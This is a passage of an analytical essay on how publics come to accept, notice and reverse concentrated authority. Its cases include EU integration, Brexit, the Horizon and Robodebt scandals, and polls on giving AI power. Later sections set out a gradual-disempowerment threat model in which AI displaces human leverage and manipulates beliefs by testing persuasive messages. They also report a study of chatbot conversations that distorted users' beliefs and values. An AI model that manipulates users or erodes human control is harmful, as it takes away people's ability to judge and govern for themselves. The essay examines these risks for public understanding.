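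Early scholars of European integration, known as neofunctionalists, predicted that integration would become more controversial as European institutions took on more tasks, and that the controversy would produce demands for still more integration. Hooghe and Marks (2005), in *The Neofunctionalists Were (almost) Right*, conclude that the controversy arose as predicted but did not lead to those demands.

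In *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century* (2019), Hooghe and Marks explain the change. Governments can gain by making rules together because trade and finance cross borders. Ministers, officials and business groups bargain mostly over money, and they can usually compromise. Once the decision reaches voters in an election or a referendum, it also becomes a question of national identity, on which compromise is much harder. Parties that formed around taxes and welfare are often divided over that question, while nationalist parties are not. Governments then have to consider voters at home when they negotiate. Hooghe and Marks call this condition a *constraining dissensus* in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009).

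Voters began to constrain governments almost at once. In June 1992 Danes rejected the Maastricht Treaty with 50.7 percent of the vote, and in September the French approved it with only 51 percent. But support had begun to fall in 1990 and 1991, before governments signed the treaty, as The Independent's *People's will turns against EU ideals* reported, so the treaty can't have started the decline. *Post-Maastricht Blues*, a study of eight long-standing member states, attributes the fall mainly to the planned currency and its expected effect on national budgets. On that view, people were worried about money at least as much as identity.

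Most of the lost supporters seem to have become indifferent rather than opposed to membership. In 1997 only 15 percent called it "a bad thing", up from 12 percent in 1985.

The euro crisis did more damage. After 2009, several governments that used the currency could no longer borrow at interest rates they could afford, and the others lent them money in return for deep spending cuts. In Eurobarometer surveys, trust in the European Union fell from 57 percent in spring 2007 to 31 percent in autumn 2013, while trust in national governments fell from 41 percent to 23 percent. A Greek pensioner could blame Greek politicians, the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund or the German government, but could vote only against the Greek politicians.

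Yet the EU gained powers, including the supervision of large banks, during the years when people trusted it least. Hooghe and Marks describe the neofunctionalist explanation, which is that governments had become dependent on what they had already built. They had created a common currency without a common budget to cushion shocks, and by the time this arrangement failed, abandoning the currency looked more expensive than repairing it. In July 2015, 61 percent of Greek voters rejected their lenders' terms. Eight days later their government accepted terms that were at least as harsh, because the alternative was probably to leave the euro, which most Greeks wanted to keep. Trust in the EU was back to 52 percent by spring 2025.

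#### Did Europeans agree to it?

There is a good case that politicians integrated Europe with voters' knowledge and consent. National parliaments ratified every treaty, and voters kept electing the parties that had signed them. In 1975, two years after Britain joined, 67 percent of its voters chose to stay. By early 2005, Hooghe and Marks had counted 28 national referendums on integration in 17 member and candidate countries. In the 1992 survey, 76 percent supported efforts to unify Western Europe, and people in every member country except Denmark wanted, on average, faster integration. Intergovernmentalist scholars add that each treaty was a bargain between national governments, which gave up only as much authority as the deal needed.

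The same survey found that only 44 percent had recently heard anything about the Maastricht Treaty. So most Europeans had agreed to a general direction, but far fewer had agreed to a specific currency and its rules. The argument from consent is weakest where voters rejected a treaty. Denmark held a second vote in 1993, after winning exemptions that included the currency, and Ireland held second votes on two later treaties. French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005, but governments then put most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, and neither country held a referendum on it.

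#### Brexit

The Lisbon Treaty also gave members an explicit right to leave. Britain voted to use it on June 23, 2016, by 51.9 to 48.1 percent. It left the EU on January 31, 2020, and the single market eleven months later, four and a half years after the vote.

Hooghe and Marks explain that the talks were so unequal because a country that is leaving needs the others' consent to any favorable terms, whereas a member can block a new treaty by withholding its own. Britain also had far more to lose, since it sent 43.4 percent of its exports to the EU in 2016. This dependence made leaving expensive, but Britain still left the single market, which some scholars had concluded it would not do. Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods.

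*The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by the end of 2025 the decision to leave the EU had made Britain's economy 6 to 8 percent smaller than it would have been, and investment 12 to 13 percent lower. The losses built up steadily over the decade, so they were not apparent in any single year. Nobody can observe how Britain would have done if it had stayed, and the estimate is disputed. Jessop's *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’* accepts that there was some damage but considers the figure almost entirely wrong. Britain's official budget forecaster has assumed a long-run productivity loss of about 4 percent.

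Ten years after the vote, 29 percent of Britons thought it had been right to leave and 58 percent thought it had been wrong, according to *Ten years after the Brexit referendum* (Kellner, 2026). The law allowed Britain to leave and allows it to rejoin, but it might not get back its old exemptions from the euro and from passport-free travel. When the pollster YouGov asked in July 2025 simply whether Britain should rejoin, 54 percent were in favor and 32 percent against. When it mentioned that Britain might have to rejoin without those exemptions, 36 percent were in favor and 45 percent against.

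Here too, it is hard to tell whether people blame the decision or how it was carried out. In More in Common's *Brexit 10 Years On* (2026), 46 percent said that Brexit could have worked but politicians had handled it badly, and 35 percent said it was never going to work. Voters who hold the first view can regret how Brexit turned out and still think they were right to vote for it. CBS News' *10 years after "Brexit" vote* (2026) found that politicians had little desire to reopen the question.

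### British utilities

Britain's Labour government nationalized electricity in 1948 and gas in 1949. Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government privatized gas in 1986 and water in England and Wales in 1989, and began privatizing electricity in 1990. In *Disempowering the public*, Tinline (2026) is struck by how similar the arguments for nationalization and privatization were. Both times, reformers said that one interest had too much power and that a change of owner would reduce waste, lower prices and increase investment. Customers eventually complained of rising prices and worsening service after both changes.

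More than 500 undertakings supplied electricity in Britain before 1948, and local councils owned well over half of them. Nationalization moved authority from these many owners to a few public boards. The government later privatized British Gas as a single company, which remained the only supplier for most households for about ten years, and households still can't choose their water company.

Complaints differed by industry. After inflation, household electricity became cheaper during the 1990s, while the average water bill rose about 40 percent between privatization and 2015. Water companies also borrowed heavily, paid large dividends and released sewage into rivers. In July 2024, 82 percent of Britons told YouGov that water companies should be in the public sector, up from 59 percent in 2017. This is clear evidence that the public wants a change, though nobody ever asked voters about the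 water sale by itself.

Each change of ownership was a power reversal in the sense that the old owner lost its authority. But the authority went to another concentrated holder, so customers had no more say than before. Before privatization, they could at least in principle complain to ministers about a public board. Since then, ministers have been able to blame the regulator, the regulator to blame the company, and the company to blame the price limits the regulator sets.

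The cost of taking an industry back depends a good deal on whether the arrangement has an end date. Private train companies ran services under fixed-term contracts, and in 2025 the government began taking the services over as the contracts expired, paying little compensation. Water companies, by contrast, own their pipes and reservoirs, and pension funds and other lenders have put tens of billions of pounds into the companies. The government has said that buying them back would cost about £100 billion. Campaigners think the true figure is much lower, though still well above zero.

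### Horizon

Tinline uses the writer Dan Davies's term *accountability sink* for a decision that an organization hands to a rule book so that no person is answerable for it. When a computer applies the rules, the decision looks even less like anyone's choice.

Self-employed subpostmasters run most of Britain's post offices. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that replaced paper accounts subpostmasters could check themselves. Faults in the software made money seem to be missing. The Post Office told subpostmasters that their contracts obliged them to make up the apparent shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. About 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

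English law made the faults harder to prove. Prosecutors who relied on computer records once had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and from April 2000 courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters had no access to such evidence because Fujitsu and the Post Office kept the error logs.

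The presumption can mislead even when a system is nearly always right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 10,000 subpostmasters steal in a given year and that the software reports a false shortfall at one branch in 500. It will then flag about 20 honest people along with the 10 thieves. Although the software is right about 99.8 percent of branches, two-thirds of the people it flags are innocent.

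Several other things hid the errors. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so no outside prosecutor weighed the evidence in those cases. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble. For years the Post Office also denied that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely, although they could. The thousand convictions were spread across the country over sixteen years, at little more than one a week, and each looked like a local story about a dishonest shopkeeper.

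The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009. One of them, Alan Bates, helped organize a campaign, and 555 people eventually sued the Post Office together. Suing as a group let them show a pattern, pay for experts with an investor's money and force the disclosure of Fujitsu's error records, which none of them could have done alone. A former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, testified about the remote changes. In December 2019 the Post Office settled and admitted it had got things wrong, and days later the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls.

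### Robodebt

From April 2015, an Australian government department tested a new way to find people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each two-week period, but the tax office had only annual figures. The department divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported, a method known as *income averaging*.

Suppose a student earns 2,000 Australian dollars every two weeks for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 every two weeks. She therefore seems to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 two-week periods when she claimed benefits, and the government sends her a bill. Averaging is accurate only for people whose income hardly varies, and many people claim benefits because their income varies.

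Before 2015, officials usually checked a mismatch with the employer. Under the scheme Australians came to call Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

Some officials knew of the main problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. There is no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the department designing the scheme at the time. Members of an administrative tribunal later ruled against averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the tribunal did not publish decisions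 at that level and the department did not appeal them, so each ruling helped only one person.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government continued the scheme for almost three more years. It had counted the expected savings in its budget, and in May 2019 it won re-election. In February 2019, lawyers from a public legal aid agency had brought a first test case to the Federal Court. The government cancelled the client's debt, which removed the need for a ruling, but the lawyers filed a second case in June. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone, and days later it conceded in court that the debt in the second case was unlawful.

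### How long it took

| | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| First harm | 1999 | April 2015 |
| National publicity | May 2009, after about 10 years | December 2016, after 20 months |
| Official admission | December 2019, after about 20 years | November 2019, after 4 years and 7 months |
| Repayments to a large group of victims | From 2020, after about 21 years | From July 2020, after 5 years and 3 months |

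The starting dates are approximate, and some victims had complained to officials and local reporters long before the national press covered their complaints. Robodebt probably became public sooner because it harmed so many people at once. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients could find one another online within days.

Publicity did not bring a quick admission in either case. The Post Office kept denying the problem for more than ten years after the *Computer Weekly* article, and the Australian government did so for nearly three years after the criticism of 2016. Both times, a court case ended the denial by putting the organization's decisions before a judge who could demand documents.

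Redress also came slowly. Until 2024, subpostmasters with convictions had to appeal one by one. That January, the television network ITV broadcast a drama about Bates and his fellow campaigners. Within ten days the prime minister had promised a law to clear the convicted subpostmasters together, and Parliament passed it in May. Nearly all the important facts in the drama had been public for four years, but it gave viewers particular victims to care about and a chief executive to blame. She gave up a royal honor in the week after it aired. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes claims that were still slow and adversarial two years later. By then the Post Office had paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, according to its *We apologise unreservedly*.

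Responsibility is still unsettled. When the public inquiry published its first volume in July 2025, the Post Office (2025) apologized and said that "lots of people made choices over two decades". That is true, and having so many people involved makes it difficult to charge any one of them. In mid-2026 the inquiry's last report was delayed again, and the police were waiting for it before recommending charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

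### How these cases differ from leaders

Horizon and Robodebt don't fully fit the pattern of a welcomed centralizer, because the public hardly knew about them when they began. But people trusted the Post Office, and many Australians approved of recovering overpaid benefits. In both cases the first victims belonged to a group that others found easy to suspect, as in El Salvador, where the police have arrested innocent people along with gang members.

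Insiders mattered here too. Roll's evidence confirmed what the subpostmasters had been saying, much as an air force commander's remark to reporters in 1988 confirmed what Chile's opposition had been saying.

Many subpostmasters kept quiet because they believed they were the only ones affected, and some thought the mistake must be their own. Czechs under Communist rule, by contrast, knew after 1968 that most of their neighbors agreed with them, but kept quiet because they were afraid. People in the subpostmasters' position need information more than courage, and the organization harming them may be the only one that has that information.

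Voters also had less influence. At the 2019 election, Australians kept the government that ran Robodebt, probably because the scheme was one issue among many and most of them had never received a bill from it. In 2022 they elected a party that had promised the royal commission that investigated the scheme, but the scheme had ended more than two years earlier.

Removing the people in charge may also change little when an institution depends heavily on a system. The Post Office changed its chief executive in 2019 and lost in court that December, but it was still running Horizon in 2025 because every branch kept its accounts on the system and the replacement was years late. Australia, by contrast, could stop income averaging with one announcement because nothing else relied on it.

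## What people now think about giving AI systems authority

Few Britons had heard of Horizon in 1999, so few had an opinion about it. AI gets far more attention. The companies that build it promise prosperity, as many past centralizers did, and pollsters now ask people directly whether they want what these companies offer. Most of these polls cover only the United States, where people usually say no.

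### Polls about a future run by AI

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026) published the results in late November in *Building an unpopular world*. Sixty-eight percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Only 20 percent welcomed a world without work. Fifty-eight percent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

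Teslo concludes that Americans reject AI even when it goes right. But some may have said no to a benevolent superintelligence because they doubted it would be benevolent. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two months earlier, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Answers to the button question also depend on the options offered. A button either stops AI or leaves it alone, so people who want to slow it down must choose between the two. When Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, fewer than a third chose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Pew Research Center, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and AP-NORC, in *Most adults think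 AI is developing too fast* (2026), asked only about speed.

| Poll of US adults | Date | Question, in summary | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| AP-NORC (2,140 people) | September 24–28, 2026 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
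| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026 | Which of four options comes closest to what AI companies should do? | 47% slow down, 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety |
| Blue Rose, reported by Teslo (just over 2,000 people) | Published November 28, 2026 | Would you push a button to stop AI from advancing? | 58% yes |

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten people said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about half said the same of promoting innovation, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. But people could call every goal important without having to choose between them.

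For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, put either governments or technology companies in charge of the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose the proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 percent. The gaps between governments and companies, and between national and international rules, were only about a quarter as large.

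The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. American polls are therefore a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Respondents in all seven countries, including China, agreed on average that "AI requires regulation". But the experiment measured how people want others to control AI. Someone could want strict rules and still be glad to let a well-regulated system decide who gets a loan.

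### Whom people trust

Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac put the share at 74 percent, compared with 24 percent who have some or a lot of trust. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 74 percent were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but it did not run that poll. Quinnipiac also found that more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 percent).

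Americans have more confidence in AI than in its makers. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 46 percent of 5,154 adults surveyed online in July 2026 were confident that AI would act in the public interest. The total had barely changed since late 2024, but confidence had fallen from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and risen from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Republicans had won the White House in between, so some people were probably judging the government as much as the technology.

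Some of the people building AI are much keener to hand over control. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that many in San Francisco see giving control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. This is based on a few weeks of conversations, not a survey, but Lundgren and Tallberg found a similar but smaller gap. People with high incomes, a good education and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did.

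### Where people have seemed more willing

Older surveys sometimes found more support for AI in government. In a 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, a quarter of Europeans favored letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of their national legislators' seats to an AI. Fifty-one percent of Europeans were in favor. Support was 66 percent in Spain, but 69 percent of Britons were against.

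The second question invited people to get rid of politicians, and many may have been responding to that rather than to the idea of AI. They also answered before ChatGPT made AI familiar. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people tend to accept AI that helps a person judge and to be more skeptical of AI that replaces human judgment. Giving an AI a legislator's seat is clearly replacement, so the 2021 result is unusual.

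Rejecting AI rule in general is weak evidence that people would refuse a particular proposal to give AI authority. Adserà and colleagues found that most people put democracy ahead of everything else when they have to choose in a survey. Yet voters in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia approved constitutions that weakened checks on their presidents. Ecuador's president had asked voters for help against corrupt elites, not whether they wanted to live under one man. A pollster who asked whether AI should award the contracts that corrupt officials now rig might get a very different answer from the one Blue Rose got.

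#### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made roughly that offer in September 2025. He presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would oversee public procurement and be immune to bribes and threats, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Diella had begun as a chatbot on the government's website. The German broadcaster DW quoted Rama promising that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible". Albanians never voted on the idea, because he announced it four months after they re-elected his party. When he presented Diella to parliament, opposition members shouted and banged their desks until the speaker suspended the debate.

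Diella may not have made any decisions so far. An Albanian IT expert told DW that there was no public evidence of it making decisions on its own. In August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In October the economy minister promised to start using AI in procurement that autumn, according to Albanian broadcaster Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026), but the government's Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* (2026) put the target at the autumn of the following year. In November, Diella presented a plan for centralized procurement in a video message, as a spokesperson would, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve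 të Përqendruara*.

Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. EFE's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony on Diella's first anniversary. Nobody had been indicted by August, and the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. But the case shows a weakness in Rama's promise, because the officials who choose an AI's data and instructions can still take bribes.

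#### Candidates who promised to obey a machine

Voters have occasionally been able to choose AI in elections. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, promising to let AI guide the city's policies. He came last of three candidates with about 4,000 votes, or 9 percent. In 2024 a man in Cheyenne, Wyoming, promised to let a chatbot make all his decisions as mayor and got about 3 percent of the primary vote. A British candidate who campaigned as "AI Steve" that summer got 179 votes in a parliamentary election.

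These results fit the polls, but unknown candidates without a party usually do badly whatever they promise. Nine percent is quite good for a novelty candidate. A much better test would be a popular leader who let AI make most decisions, but no country has had one.

### What people actually let AI do

People use AI much more than their opinions of it suggest. In the United States, daily personal use rose from 14 to 21 percent of adults between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter used chatbots every day, mostly for searching and work, although more people expected AI to harm them than help them. In March 2026, 51 percent told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they used AI for research, but only 21 percent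 thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time.

People can use AI to look something up without giving it authority. In the Rutgers survey on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures, fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision unsupervised, and about half wanted no AI involved. Many more would let it assist, including 34 percent for hiring and 26 percent for parole.

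It may be hard to keep an AI that assists with decisions from effectively making them. A parole officer with two minutes to review each AI recommendation officially has the final say, but will probably approve nearly all of them. The prisoner can't tell how carefully the officer looked. About three-quarters of Americans want employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people, which suggests that people can't easily tell for themselves.

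People also hand personal decisions to AI outside any institution. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It used AI to look for conversations that could distort a person's view of reality, replace their own values, or lead them to act against those values. For example, a user might ask whether their partner is manipulative, accept the chatbot's answer, and send a breakup message it wrote.

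| Risk to the user | Share of conversations with a severe risk |
|---|---|
| False beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments that aren't their own | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that don't fit their values | About 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but at these rates a chatbot that held 10 million conversations a day would have about 7,700 of the first kind. Milder cases occurred in roughly one conversation in 50 to 70. The share of risky conversations grew between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why.

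Users rated the risky conversations more favorably than others. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted the chatbot's judgment or sent a message it had written, and some people wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated those conversations favorably. Few people rate conversations, and those who do may not be typical. Even so, satisfaction looks like a poor guide to these risks, because people seem to enjoy handing over a judgment and to regret it only later, if at all.

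### Votes against data centers

The clearest political resistance to AI so far has been opposition to data centers. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

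Opponents of data centers mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent of people would support a new data center in their area and 28 percent would oppose it. Support fell to 23 percent if the center would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. When asked about their greatest concern, 29 percent named higher electricity costs, 24 percent blackouts and 21 percent job losses.

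So the votes don't show that people were resisting AI's authority. Some voters may also have wanted to resist it, and a local measure gave them a rare chance to act on that. But a town that turns away a data center has no say over whether its employers, banks and schools use AI running elsewhere.

### Enthusiasm and reliance

The Rutgers surveys of late 2024 and summer 2026 suggest that reliance on AI is growing without enthusiasm. Enthusiasm here means wanting AI to do or decide more, while reliance means depending on it, whether or not one likes it. With elected centralizers, enthusiasm and reliance usually begin together, because a leader needs votes before he can make people depend on him. But people can come to depend on AI just because it is useful to someone, such as an employer.

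| Share of Americans who | Late 2024 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used a major AI tool | 50% | 72% |
| Use AI for work (employed adults) | 32% | 44% |
| Are confident that AI will act in the public interest | About 46% | 46% |
| Are angry about AI | 19% | 30% |

The two surveys recruited people online without random sampling, so small changes may mean little. But the growth in use is large and matches NORC's figures. Using AI doesn't seem to make people comfortable with it. Forty-eight percent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

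Competition can produce this pattern even if everyone would rather avoid it. In an invented example, two accounting firms each earn 10 if neither lets AI handle its clients' affairs. If only one does, it earns 12 and its rival earns 4. If both do, they cut their prices and each earns 8. Each firm earns more with AI whatever the other decides, so both adopt it and end up earning less than before. Their owners could then truthfully tell a pollster that they wish AI had never arrived, even though they chose to use it.

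Employees often have even less choice. Thirty-one percent of employed Americans told the Rutgers team that their job requires them to use AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

This is closer to the euro crisis, when governments' dependence on the currency gave a distrusted EU more power, than to Communist Czechoslovakia, where people hid their discontent. Americans freely tell pollsters that they are unhappy about AI. If AI gains authority through dependence despite this distrust, public opinion may never turn against it, because AI would never have had majority support.

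Early suspicion of AI could still help. Hungarians gave Fidesz a two-thirds majority in parliament before they had reason to fear it, whereas 86 percent of Americans already want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. But voters who share this concern have no obvious party to choose. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

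## Does the historical record show that a handover to AI could be noticed and reversed?

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want humans to stay in charge. If AI gains authority anyway, the history of welcomed centralizers offers a hopeful argument that people could take it back:

1. Publics have often noticed the harm that came from authority they had welcomed.
2. Once they noticed, they have often taken that authority back.
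3. The conditions that let them do both would still hold during a gradual handover to AI.
4. So people could notice and reverse such a handover.

The historical record gives good evidence that people notice harms they feel directly, such as shortages, but weaker evidence that they would notice changes to courts or errors inside a computer system. It also gives some evidence that a handover could be reversed, since about half of the democracies that have broken down since 1994 recovered, but most of those recoveries soon faltered.

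The third premise is a forecast, so no past case can prove it. But researchers can ask what people relied on in those cases and whether AI would take it away. Those who study gradual disempowerment fear it would. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) brought their worry to a wide audience in October.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why governments and markets give people much of what they want. First, people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate, so they have an interest in keeping people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society where it didn't apply.

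AI could weaken both strikes and votes. A strike doesn't hurt an employer who can do without the strikers, and a government that doesn't need its citizens' work has less to lose by ignoring their votes.

| | How it depends on people now | What AI could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | In the United States, pay for work is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70% | Workers, and later the people who decide what to buy and where to invest |
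| Culture | Ideas spread only if people adopt them and pass them on | Writers, teachers and friends, and part of the audience |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police | Most taxed work, and the staff who carry out orders |

Businesses serve people who have money, and most people have money because an employer needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually compete at nearly every mental task, which would leave workers few other tasks to move to. Companies that kept close human supervision would then lose business to faster and cheaper rivals that didn't. This shift could begin before AI can do the work, because students and employers have little reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to take over.

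People would probably lose out first to other people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, suggests that teams of humans and AI could win work from unaided humans even if the AI had shifted the team's judgments away from its members' values. The work would then reflect human values less, even though every team still included a human.

Historically, beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief even if its human followers did badly. They could also test thousands of versions of a message and find the most persuasive one before people learned to recognize the manipulation.

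Governments have extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictatorship has to staff its police with people, who can refuse an order. A government that got its revenue by taxing AI companies and used AI for policing would have less reason to restrain itself. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, they might become too complicated for citizens or legislators to understand without asking another AI.

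People could lose their say over what the economy is for even as their living standards rise. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose peoples have little influence over the countries around them. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

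A healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. If wages disappeared, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to weaken the rules that limit them, as tobacco companies did.

A made-up example shows why this interaction matters. Suppose that people start with 100 points of influence in each of the economy, culture and the state, and that AI directly removes 2 points a year from each. If the three don't affect one another, people keep some influence for 50 years. Now suppose that each also loses, every year, a tenth of the other two's combined losses so far. After five years people have lost 15 points in each instead of 10, a difference hardly anyone could notice. After ten years they have lost 52 instead of 20,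 and in the fourteenth year they lose their remaining influence.

Nobody knows how strong the interaction would be. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss could cause the next, but they don't estimate how fast this would happen.

### Governments that live on oil

Governments that live on oil are the closest thing today to a government that doesn't need its people's work. Political scientists call their countries *rentier states* because the governments live on rents, here the profits from a natural resource, more than on taxes. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) sums up the theory as "no taxation, no representation", a reversal of an old American slogan.

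Scholars disagree about whether relying on oil makes countries less democratic. Oil states differ from other countries in many ways, so comparing Saudi Arabia with Sweden reveals little about the effect of oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals.

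Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross reexamined the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s but found that oil had clearly hindered democracy since about 1980. They attributed the change to the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to receive profits that used to go to foreign companies.

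A later study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), followed 36 countries whose oil production fell for at least ten years. Ten years after peak production, 33 were more democratic. Much of the world became more democratic in the same decades, so their gain relative to other countries is a better measure. That gain averaged 9 percentage points after 15 years, and about 20 points among the larger producers.

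This is fairly good evidence that it matters whether a government depends on its people, although falling oil income can also bring a government down just by causing an economic crisis. It gives less reason to hope that a handover to AI could be reversed, because those countries' oil ran down without anyone having to win a political fight, and AI won't run out the way an oil field does.

Established democracies may be safer. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. But most Norwegian adults work and pay substantial taxes, so their government never stopped needing them. *Crude Democracy*, a book about resource-rich countries, argues that oil can support democracy as well as autocracy. For example, rich people have less reason to fear majority rule if oil revenue, rather than taxes on their property, pays for programs for the poor. That would help less with AI, because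 the government would have to tax the rich people who own the AI companies.

*Position* (2026) applies the oil comparison to AI and proposes a tax on each *token*, the small unit of text that AI models read and write. It urges governments to pass the tax soon, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The paper overstates the comparison when it says most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both are high-income countries. Many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed, which is closer to the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A token tax could pay for a lot, but it would also get the government used to relying on AI revenue, so it wouldn't make the government need its citizens again.

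The problem would probably be worse with AI than in oil states in one respect, because oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks. AI profits would go first to private companies, as much of the oil money did before the 1970s. A country with no such companies could lose its income tax revenue and have nothing to replace it.

### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control to AI leave out how people react and include only forces that speed up the loss. Yet disruptive machines have repeatedly provoked organized resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots that began in 1830.

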